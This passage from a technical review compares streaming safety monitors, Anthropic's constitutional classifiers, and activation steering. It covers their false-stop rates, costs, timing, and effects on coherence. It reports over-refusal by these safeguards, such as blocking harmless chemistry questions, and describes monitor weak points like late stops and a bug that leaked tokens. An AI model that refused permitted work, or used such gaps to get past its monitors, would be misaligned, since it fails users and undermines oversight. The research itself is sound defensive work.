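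In another experiment, the developers found that stopping earlier produced more false stops. When they replaced the mean of the 16 scores with the highest, StreamGuard intervened in time in 95.1% of cases, 2.5 percentage points more than with the mean, but its false positive rate on XSTest rose by half, to 6.8%. With the lowest score, it intervened in time in 82.5% of cases and had a false positive rate of 4.1%.

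### Releasing one sentence at a time

SentGuard checks each sentence before releasing it. Its developers trained it on about 56,000 whole and partial conversations, with many of the partial ones cut just after the first sign of harm. It caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences. A "sentence" here is any stretch of text that ends in a comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, and it averages about ten tokens. This makes the result more impressive than it sounds, but it also means the guard has less context than two ordinary sentences would give it.

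The false positive rate for flags raised during the response averaged 7.41%, but ranged from about 4.5% on two of the five sets to 15.2% on another. The developers used a strict setting, in which the guard blocks text it labels "uncertain" as well as text it labels "unsafe". A looser setting lets uncertain text continue. The strict setting seems a questionable default for partial text, which is often uncertain only because the model hasn't yet written the sentence that would settle the matter.

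The developers argue that judging whole sentences gives steadier results than judging tokens, but their results support this only weakly. On the four datasets made by other researchers, SentGuard wrongly flagged 8.1% of harmless responses on average, and the token-level Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 8.5%. Most of SentGuard's advantage in the five-dataset average comes from the developers' own dataset, and SentGuard was trained on the training portion of that dataset. The developers also found that training on partial text greatly improved early detection. But that comparison leaves out false positives, so part of the improvement could come from the guard flagging all text more readily, whether or not it is harmful.

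The design does reduce delay. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check, while the main model writes the next sentence. In a simulation with 160-token responses, this added 36 milliseconds in total at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. Pausing the model for each check would have added 576 milliseconds. The user also has to wait until the model has written the first sentence and it has passed its check.

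### The delay on every response

*AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor designed to add almost no delay. It consists of three linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text. Together they have 387 trainable numbers. The first probe estimates whether harm is about to begin ($f_t$). The second looks for signs that the response is supportive or calming ($c_t$), and the third measures how far the response has drifted in an unsafe direction from the prompt ($r_t$). The monitor combines them into one score and smooths it:

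$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t, \qquad m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the second and third probes. The monitor fires when $m_t$ crosses a threshold. Smoothing limits the influence of any single odd token.

The second probe is meant to keep the monitor from flagging harmless answers that contain alarming words, such as a reply to someone in distress. It seems to work. On a set of advice responses, the first probe alone scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one 69% of the time. Adding the second probe raised this to 84%.

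In *AERIC*'s timing test, the AERIC monitor increased the average response time by 2.34%, and Qwen3Guard-Stream by 79.40%. AERIC adds less time because its probes reuse numbers the main model has already computed, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream is a second language model that must process every token itself. The test used 63 harmful prompts, answers of at most 64 tokens and a single graphics processor. On about half of the prompts, answers took an average of 1.21 seconds without a monitor, 1.24 with AERIC and 2.15 with Qwen3Guard-Stream.

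Zibakhsh and colleagues found much the same on different hardware. Qwen3Guard-Stream added 84–89% to the time per token, the activation-reading SingProbe added less than 2%, and ToRA, which runs a lightly modified copy of the model's upper layers alongside the original, added 3–4%. But both studies paired Qwen3Guard-Stream with a model that was either similar in size or twice as large. A guard takes far less time relative to a much larger model. In *Predict, Don't React*, a guard's decision took 24–97% of the time an 8-billion-parameter model needed for one token, but 2–10% of the time a 70-billion-parameter model needed. For a company serving a frontier model, the extra spending on computing would probably become noticeable before the delay to users did.

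Monitors that use less compute can be less accurate. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless responses, SingProbe caught 71.8% of harmful responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7%. But on harmless responses from another dataset, SingProbe flagged 4.8% and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 8.6%, so some of Qwen3Guard-Stream's extra detection came with more false stops.

The accuracy figures reported in *AERIC* are hard to interpret. On one set of harmful prompts, the monitor flagged 64% of responses within 64 tokens, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. However, the developers had tuned AERIC's threshold to allow flags on up to 10% of harmless examples but left Qwen3Guard-Stream at its standard setting. They also counted every flag on a response to a harmful prompt as a success, whether or not the response was harmful. AERIC flagged 57.5% of these responses within eight tokens, which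 suggests that it was often reacting to the prompt. The developers warn that automatic stops can produce "confusing truncations" and unnecessary refusals.

### Harmless answers to prompts that look harmful

The main argument for reading the response is that a harmful-looking prompt often leads to a harmless answer. Mishra and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by giving the same prompts to seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Another language model judged the responses, and two people checked a sample of 1,050. All three agreed on 90% of the sample.

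The original datasets labelled 3,178 of the prompts as malicious. Only 509 prompts, whatever their label, drew a harmful response from any of the seven models, so at least 2,669 (84%) of the prompts labelled malicious received only harmless responses. A prompt filter that followed the labels perfectly would have rejected all 3,178 before any model responded, and at least 93% of the responses it prevented would have been harmless.

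Refusals count as harmless responses, so it doesn't follow that 84% of the blocked users would have lost something useful. About 84% of the prompts labeled "malicious" came from collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions, and the rest were direct requests for harmful content. A model that ignores an injection and carries on has given a harmless response, but few operators would regret blocking the attempt.

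The differences between models are more persuasive. Of the 509 prompts that produced any harm, 159 did so with only one model and 18 with all seven. A filter that sees only the prompt can't account for which model will answer, so it must either block prompts that most models answer safely or let through some that a particular model answers harmfully. A monitor that reads the response avoids that choice. It is still unknown whether such a monitor would save more harmless answers than it wrongly interrupted, because Mishra and colleagues tested classifiers at fixed points in the response but did not use them to stop responses.

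### From test sets to ordinary use

Like other safety benchmarks, the test sets for these monitors contain a much higher proportion of harmful text than real traffic does. Many of their harmless responses are also refusals or careful answers on dangerous subjects, so the false positive rates probably overstate how often the monitors would stop harmless answers to ordinary users.

*PGuard* tests its guard on real harmless traffic, which is rare. Averaged over several text datasets, versions of the guard flagged 2.3–2.8% of responses and blocked 3.7–5.1% of requests before any output. On traffic that included images, the guard flagged only 0.07–0.18% of responses. At the 2.3% rate, a user who received 100 harmless answers would have about a 90% chance of losing at least one, if the errors were independent. Other guards in the same test had broadly similar rates on responses, so the problem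 isn't unique to this one.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but detection also falls quickly. When Zibakhsh and colleagues cut the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, detection by Qwen3Guard-Stream fell from 84.7% to 61.0%, and ToRA and SingProbe lost about as much. A 1% limit is still 20 times the 0.05% that a widely used product might aim for. None of these experiments shows how much harm the monitors would catch at 0.05%, the level at which companies' production classifiers have to work.

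The experiments also provide little evidence on whether users still got their work done. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured this for agents that plan physical actions from instructions and camera images. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. With the least disruptive guardrail, a version of Llama Guard that wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks, it completed 59.2%. A stricter guardrail, which checked the agent's plans, wrongly flagged 26.8% and reduced completion to 45.2%. When the same guardrail also received the camera image, it wrongly flagged 18.1% and the agent completed 50.7%.

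In these results, the completion rate is close to the unguarded rate multiplied by the share of safe tasks that the guardrail lets through. For the stricter guardrail, that product is 45.3% without the image and 50.7% with it. Wrongly flagged tasks were lost, and they would have succeeded about as often as the others. The guardrails checked instructions and plans, so the figures don't cover stops partway through a response, which would also discard whatever the agent had already produced.

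## Constitutional classifiers in tests and on live traffic

Anthropic has run streaming monitors, partly on traffic from its own users, at false alarm rates far below the 1–5% that those experiments allowed. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it generates their training data from a written set of rules, the constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first system, and Cunningham and colleagues presented its successor a year later. Both systems guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but only on the topic of weapons of mass destruction.

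### From written rules to a classifier

The constitution lists topics to block and topics to allow. The version for chemical weapons blocks purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and allows explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote questions on these topics, then harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic made this synthetic data more varied by translating it, paraphrasing it and imitating the style of known jailbreaks. It also added harmless questions and answers collected by contractors.

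The list of allowed topics helps the classifiers detect harmful content as well as avoid blocking harmless users. A classifier that mistakes schoolwork for weapons research needs a high threshold to limit false positives, and it then misses more harmful content. In one experiment, adding training data on the allowed topics improved detection by over 40%.

The January 2025 system had two classifiers, both built from language models. The input classifier checked the request. The output classifier read the response without the request and, at each token, estimated the probability that the complete response would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the response ended there. During training, the estimate at token $t$ was

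$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

Here $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score, and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 4 becomes 98%. The second term is the highest probability so far, which determines whether a response is stopped in use because the system can't take back a stop. Training on that term alone can be unstable, so the researchers started with $\omega = 0$ and raised it gradually to 1.

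The researchers also gave up some accuracy to make streaming simpler. An alternative design, which classified text by predicting the next word after a written question about it, performed better in tests. The researchers used this design for the input classifier but not for the output classifier, which had to produce a score at every token.

### What the first system blocked

An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Very little of that traffic can have concerned weapons of mass destruction, so almost all of the refusals must have been false stops. The developers had put robustness first for a public test, in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

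An improved version, with rules on the same subject, refused about 1.74% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a system whose rules covered only chemical weapons and tested it on 5,000 conversations from free and paying users. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement that this increase was not statistically significant. The narrower rules may account for some of the improvement over 1.74%. None of these figures separates requests blocked before any output from answers stopped midway.

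The two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Most of the increase came from reading requests, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in the sample used for the estimate, while answers averaged about 600.

The classifiers blocked harmless requests much more often in chemistry. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% on those from GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. If every blocked question counts as a failure, even a perfect model behind these classifiers could score no more than 74% on the GPQA chemistry questions. These results, too, include both blocks before the response began and stops partway through it.

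Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while catching the same share of attacks. But a larger classifier costs more to run, and the developer has to pay to run it on all traffic unless the system can send it only the difficult cases.

### Whether the stops came early enough

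Sharma and colleagues tested whether the output classifier stopped responses before a user could read the dangerous part. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 responses to attempted jailbreaks. Where only the output classifier had caught the attempt, they cut the response at the first token that crossed the threshold, leaving what a user would have seen. A language model compared these fragments with answers from a model without safety training and judged 117 of the fragments harmful.

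The researchers describe this as a failure to stop early enough in 1.17% of attempts. The total includes the many attempts that the input classifier blocked before the model produced any output. Late stops must make up a larger share of mid-stream stops alone, but the paper doesn't give the number of mid-stream stops.

Timing also depends on the software around the classifier. In the public test of the prototype, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response.

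The same cutting procedure could have shown how much of a harmless answer remains after a false stop, but the researchers applied it only to jailbreak attempts. The test therefore doesn't show whether users with harmless requests typically lost a whole answer or only its last paragraph.

### Reading the answer with the question

Each classifier in the first system checked only one side of the exchange, so the output classifier could pass a response that looked harmless alone but was harmful as an answer to the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks the response alongside the request, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It can block a request before any output or stop an answer midway.

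In principle, the extra context should help harmless users too. A paragraph about growing a virus through many generations looks less suspicious after a nursing student's question about vaccines. But the exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier, and running it on every response increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%.

To reduce that overhead, the researchers used a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies a similar design, traces the idea to Viola and Jones (2001), who used it to find faces in images quickly.

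In Anthropic's first cascade, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier about three times as large. For every 100 exchanges, the small classifier therefore used about as much compute as 33 runs of the large one, which ran 10 times. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's total compute.

A flag from the first stage doesn't stop the response, so Anthropic could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. The system stops a harmless exchange only if the second stage also flags it. The cascade therefore can't cause more false stops than the second stage would if it checked every exchange, but it can miss harmful exchanges that the first stage doesn't flag.

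*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and consults the expensive model only when the first-stage score falls between them. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the expensive model. The system calls that model less often when many first-stage scores are extreme, but it also flags a harmless request without a second check if the first-stage score is very high.

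### Training the probe

Anthropic's final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ from all the model's layers, $W$ contains the weights, and $b$ is a constant. As before, $\sigma(z_t)$ converts the score to a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

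The probe has to score every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless introduction and only one of them turns harmful. If every token gets the label of its exchange, the introduction is labeled harmful once and harmless once, so the probe learns to give it a 50% chance of harm. A probe trained this way would tend to flag harmless openings.

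The researchers made two changes. The first was to average the raw scores over a sliding window of $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They used $M = 16$. Suppose 15 tokens in a harmless answer each score −4, which corresponds to a 1.8% probability of harm, and one stray word scores 6, or 99.8%. Without averaging, that word would stop the answer at almost any threshold. The average over the window is

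$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{15 \times (-4) + 6}{16} = -3.375$$

which corresponds to a probability of 3.3%, so the answer continues. Averaging also delays correct stops. If the text really does turn harmful and every new token scores 6, the average takes seven tokens to rise above zero, where the probability passes 50%. In the researchers' tests, detection improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and worsened when it was much longer.

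In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which *AERIC* also uses. The average works much the same way but requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The second change was a training loss that gives more weight to the positions with the highest scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

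The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The weights $w_t$ sum to 1. The constant $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores.

For example, in an exchange with three positions scored −4, −4 and 2, the third gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmless, almost the whole penalty comes from that one false alarm, which suits a system where one alarm is enough to end an answer. If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores barely count, so the probe can score the introduction as harmless without a penalty.

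To compare the designs, the researchers set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Averaging and weighting each helped the probe catch more attacks, and it did best with both. It almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much more often, but two monitors with the same refusal rate on ordinary chat can still flag harmless scientific requests at different rates.

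The second stage can correct some of these errors. When the probe's score crosses its threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If a harmless virology question gets 4 from the probe and −6 from the classifier, the final score is −0.5. With a cut-off at zero, the answer would continue. If the classifier gave it −4, the final score would be 0.4 and the answer would stop, even though a classifier score of −4 corresponds to a probability of harm below 2%. The combination caught more attacks than either part alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. But the probe's score still gets slightly more than half the weight, so the second stage probably doesn't eliminate the probe's tendency to flag science.

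### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with the three designs that led to it. The refusal rates in the table include both responses blocked before any output and responses stopped midway. The compute figures cover only the safeguards and are relative to the oldest design.

| System | Model it guarded | Relative computing cost | Refusal rate on production traffic |
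|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Replacing the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier roughly halved refusals, and the cascade kept them at that level with less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade but refuses almost 40% more queries, about 500 per million instead of 360. The probe's errors on scientific requests could explain part of the increase.

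These comparisons are rough, because the systems guarded different models and checked different traffic. Serious successful attacks fell from 13 with the oldest design to one with the newest. Testers made fewer attempts against the newest system, but successes per attempt also fell, by almost three-quarters.

The saving is also large in absolute terms. The first published system added almost 25% to the cost of running the model, while Anthropic estimates that the final one would add about 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. With so little added expense, the monitor's main drawback is the work it interrupts.

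### Two refusal rates for the older design

Anthropic measured two versions of the design with separate input and output classifiers, so two refusal figures appear for it. The 0.38% figure is the increase in refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues found in 5,000 conversations, with rules on chemical weapons only. The 0.073% figure is the refusal rate during the first week on production traffic for a version that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

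Broader rules would normally lead to more refusals, so something else must have lowered the rate. The thresholds are a likely reason. Sharma and colleagues allowed their system to flag up to 5% of single-message conversations from WildChat and to add up to 0.5 percentage points on longer ones. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The units may also matter, because the earlier figure is a share of conversations, which can each contain several queries, while the later one is a share of queries. Some of the gap could also be chance, since the earlier figure is based on about 19 conversations.

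Anthropic's summary of the work describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The final rate of 0.05% is about 32% lower than the rebuilt version's 0.073%. The 32% figure better measures what the new design achieved, because the rebuilt version's rules were about as broad as the final system's and its thresholds were about as strict.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it said the classifiers' false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described them and by half since it released Claude Opus 4. Those ratios match drops in the overall refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.038% and from 0.073% to about 0.037%, but Anthropic did not say how it calculated them. If it used these rates, its comparison included correct refusals as well as false positives.

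### The December 2025 shadow run

The 0.05% for the final system comes from a shadow run, in which a monitor scores real traffic but cannot interrupt it. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the cases it received. Stopping everything the probe escalated would have caused about 110 times as many interruptions as stopping only what the complete system flagged.

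The live rate could be higher or lower than 0.05%, because a shadow run can't show how people respond to being stopped. A researcher who is stopped may rephrase the question several times and trigger the monitor again, which would raise the rate. Another may give up after the first stop, which would lower it, since in a shadow run the conversation continues and can produce more flags. The 0.05% figure also doesn't separate flags raised before any output from those that would have cut off an answer partway through.

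The 0.05% includes correct flags, so it is only an upper limit on the rate of false stops. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged queries were harmless, but Anthropic's summary calls the figure a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The same confusion appears in *Exstill*.

If chemists were flagged nine times as often as the average user, as the 2025 tests suggest, their flag rate would be about 0.45%. The 2026 paper doesn't break down flags by subject, although its finding about the probe and scientific requests makes such a breakdown particularly relevant.

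The rules in the shadow run covered only weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers that Anthropic was already using to block requests to Sonnet 4.5 were just as narrow, but Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warned developers that these classifiers could block legitimate requests. A monitor with broader rules has more harmless work close to its boundary. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 restrict more subjects, and Anthropic chose a larger safety margin for them, so the 0.05% can't be assumed to apply to them.

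## What activation steering does to coherence and ability

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes, which can alter every answer but doesn't end any of them. Constitutional classifiers, by contrast, leave a harmless answer alone unless they fire. Experiments on steering therefore measure the quality of complete responses, not the effects of blocking a response before output or stopping it partway through.

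A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. A long list of numbers, the residual stream, holds what the model has computed about the token so far, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. To steer the model, researchers look for a direction in these numbers that goes with some behaviour, such as honesty. They usually record the activations $h$ at one layer for a set $P$ of responses that show the behaviour and a set $N$ of responses that don't, then subtract the averages:

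$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

During generation, they add this vector to the activations at one or more chosen layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value steers the model away from the behaviour. Steering adds almost no time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with it. At least one company has disclosed steering in a commercial model, but the detailed measurements come from models that anyone can download.

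### Why strong steering breaks the text

Herbster and colleagues scaled their vector so that a strength of 1 covers the distance between the average dishonest response and the average honest one. When they added the vector to every token in Llama-3.3-70B, they chose a strength of 4. This moves a token from a typical dishonest response to three times that distance beyond the honest average, and an already honest token to four times that distance beyond it. The later layers were trained on activations from ordinary text, which seldom go that far, so their output becomes less reliable.

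Most models also rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it. If the added vector is five times as long as the original activation and points in an unrelated direction, rescaling shrinks the original information to about a fifth of its usual size, leaving the model little of the user's question to work from. The model also uses its earlier output to predict each new token, so one strange token makes the next more likely to be strange.

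Strengths from different experiments aren't directly comparable, because researchers scale $v$ in different ways. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports the length of the added vector relative to $r$, the average length of an unsteered activation at the same layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r}$$

If $\eta$ is 0.2, the addition is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

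### Coherence at increasing strength

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at increasing strengths. Their steering vector came from a copy of the model trained on insecure code, so it pushed towards harm rather than safety, but the results still show how coherence depends on strength. The prompts were 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. Another language model scored each response for coherence from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as coherent.

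| Steering strength | Coherent responses, out of 313 | Average coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94 |
| 3 | 63 | 26 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

At the higher steering strengths, many responses were no longer sentences. One response at strength 3 began with the same formatting tag repeated four times. At strength 5, the response to the same request began with a line-break tag followed by the markers models use to end a text. A safety test that only looks for harmful answers would pass both responses, although neither is a refusal. Cao and colleagues warn against treating the lack of coherent harmful answers at strength 5 as a return to safe behaviour.

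A strength of 3 isn't always this destructive. The researchers steered 16 layers at once in that test. When they steered four layers at the same strength, using a vector from a copy trained on secure code, all 313 responses were coherent.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering a model towards a behaviour with prompting it to behave that way. They tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including pirate personas, personality traits, punctuation habits, deception and imitations of Marie Curie. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the user's question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for prompting on two different models. Steered models often wrote about the behaviour instead of answering the question.

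Those averages probably exaggerate the damage from careful steering. They cover all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20, so they may include settings that no operator would choose. As strength increased, the target behaviour peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering, which suggests that some of the damage comes from noise in the vector.

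A steering strength that works for single answers can still make a model less coherent over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations in which a simulated user in distress sought support from a model steered towards compassion. When they steered every token with the same strength, coherence declined over the ten turns, and the share of repeated four-word phrases within a response rose from about 4% to about 18%. In tests on single answers, strong steering of this kind also lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

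### Knowledge and coherence can fail separately

A standard benchmark such as MMLU can fail to detect this damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as "evil", "humorous" and "sycophantic". For all but the hallucination persona, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even when the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent.

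Other common checks were little better at detecting the loss of coherence. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, did not reliably track it. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, fell modestly, and only at steering strengths above those at which coherence collapsed.

Herbster and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling more than coherence. Uniform steering towards honesty lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3.3-70B by about 13 points, from 82.2, while coherence on their own test prompts was 89, compared with 95 for the unsteered model with honest instructions. The coherence score is partly a result of their selection method, because they only accepted settings that kept at least 90% of the original coherence. But it shows that a model can still write readable text after losing much of its accuracy. Uniform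 steering towards compassion lowered the MMLU score by about 7 points at the chosen strength. At higher strengths, accuracy dropped below 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

Izawa and colleagues applied steering only to the response tokens, so the model read each exam question normally. Herbster and colleagues also steered the question's tokens, which may explain some of the extra loss. MMLU's format probably matters as well, because an answer can be a single letter, which is too short to become incoherent. A developer therefore has to test both knowledge and coherence.

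### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can also change an answer that remains coherent and accurate. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using a list of 67 behaviours from conciseness to refusal. The researchers tested three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and kept the steering strength below the point where text degenerates. Another language model scored every response from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

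Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from the particular directions and not just from disturbing the model.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either longer and more explanatory or terser. But two traits often didn't affect each other in the same way. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A developer who wanted more careful medical answers could therefore give the nursing student more caveats and less explanation.

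Because of this asymmetry, developers can't reliably predict side effects by the usual method of checking whether two steering directions are similar. Similarity gives the same prediction whichever behaviour the developer steers, but in 18–26% of the pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. The similarity measures that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

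They built a better forecast from ordinary, unsteered text. First, they trained a linear probe $r_j$ to recognise each behaviour $j$ from activations at a later layer. They then fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j \rangle$$

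The matrix maps the steering vector to its effect at the later layer, and the probe measures how far that effect points towards behaviour $j$. A positive number predicts more of the behaviour and a negative number predicts less.

For the top tenth of predicted side effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of an effect. Ong and colleagues could identify the largest effects more accurately from each behaviour's average sensitivity to steering, but this requires measurements from other steered behaviours.

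The forecast needs about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary responses, while measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered responses per model. At least a fifth of even the strongest predictions were wrong about the direction of the effect, so the forecast can help a developer decide what to test first but can't replace the tests.

### Steering for safety and steering for style

Much of this evidence comes from steering for purposes other than safety. Izawa and colleagues studied personas, and Bas and Novak a mixture of personas, style and misaligned behaviour. The list used by Ong and colleagues includes safety behaviours alongside coding, tutoring and creative writing. Herbster and colleagues came closer to a safety system by instructing models to be dishonest or dismissive and then steering against those instructions. Their test still differs from steering a model away from hazardous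 biology while it answers a harmless question about vaccines.

Excessive strength should also cause damage in safety steering, since the damage comes largely from pushing activations outside their normal range, but the strength at which it begins will vary. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed one. Safety steering often pushes towards things that models already do, such as declining or adding a caution, so it may tolerate more strength than the persona results suggest. Side effects also vary with the behaviour being steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9 other behaviours, while steering initiative affected 36.

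A safety benefit measured on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to written answers. Raj chose steering strengths using multiple-choice questions, then had another model score written responses for refusal on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering away from refusal lowered the average score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. An operator who relied on the multiple-choice results could reduce the model's ability without getting more refusals.

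### Steering only when a detector fires

One remedy is to steer an activation only when it looks wrong. Herbster and colleagues built two methods that make this decision for each token. Both measure the activation's position along the steering direction, $\rho = \langle h, \hat{v} \rangle$, where $h$ is the activation and $\hat{v}$ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. A simple classifier sets a boundary $m$ between honest and dishonest activations. If $\rho$ is at or above $m$, both methods leave the activation unchanged.

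Below the boundary, the first method moves the activation to a fixed target $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

The second reflects it across the boundary, with a constant $k$ that controls the size of the move:

$$h' = h + 2k(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

The table compares both with uniform steering on Llama-3.3-70B. The honesty and compassion scores come from prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and the MMLU scores come from ordinary exam questions.

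| Method | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Same push on every token | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Fixed target, below the boundary only | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Reflection, below the boundary only | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

With honesty steering, the fixed-target method lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, more than uniform steering did. The drop was a fifth of the model's original score. On this model, activations from neutral text fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the detector wrongly flagged harmless exam questions, and the method steered the activations for each one as far as it would for a lie.

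The target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest responses. For example, if the boundary is at 0 and honest responses average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the target is 4.6. Steering to that target would move a harmless token from −0.1, barely on the wrong side of the boundary, to 4.6. Reflection with the researchers' setting of $k = 4$ would move it to 0.7, which is still below the honest average.

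Reflection therefore does much less damage when the detector is wrong, but it also restored less honesty (62 against 77). The results also depend on the model. On Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed-target method preserved general abilities even with honesty steering.

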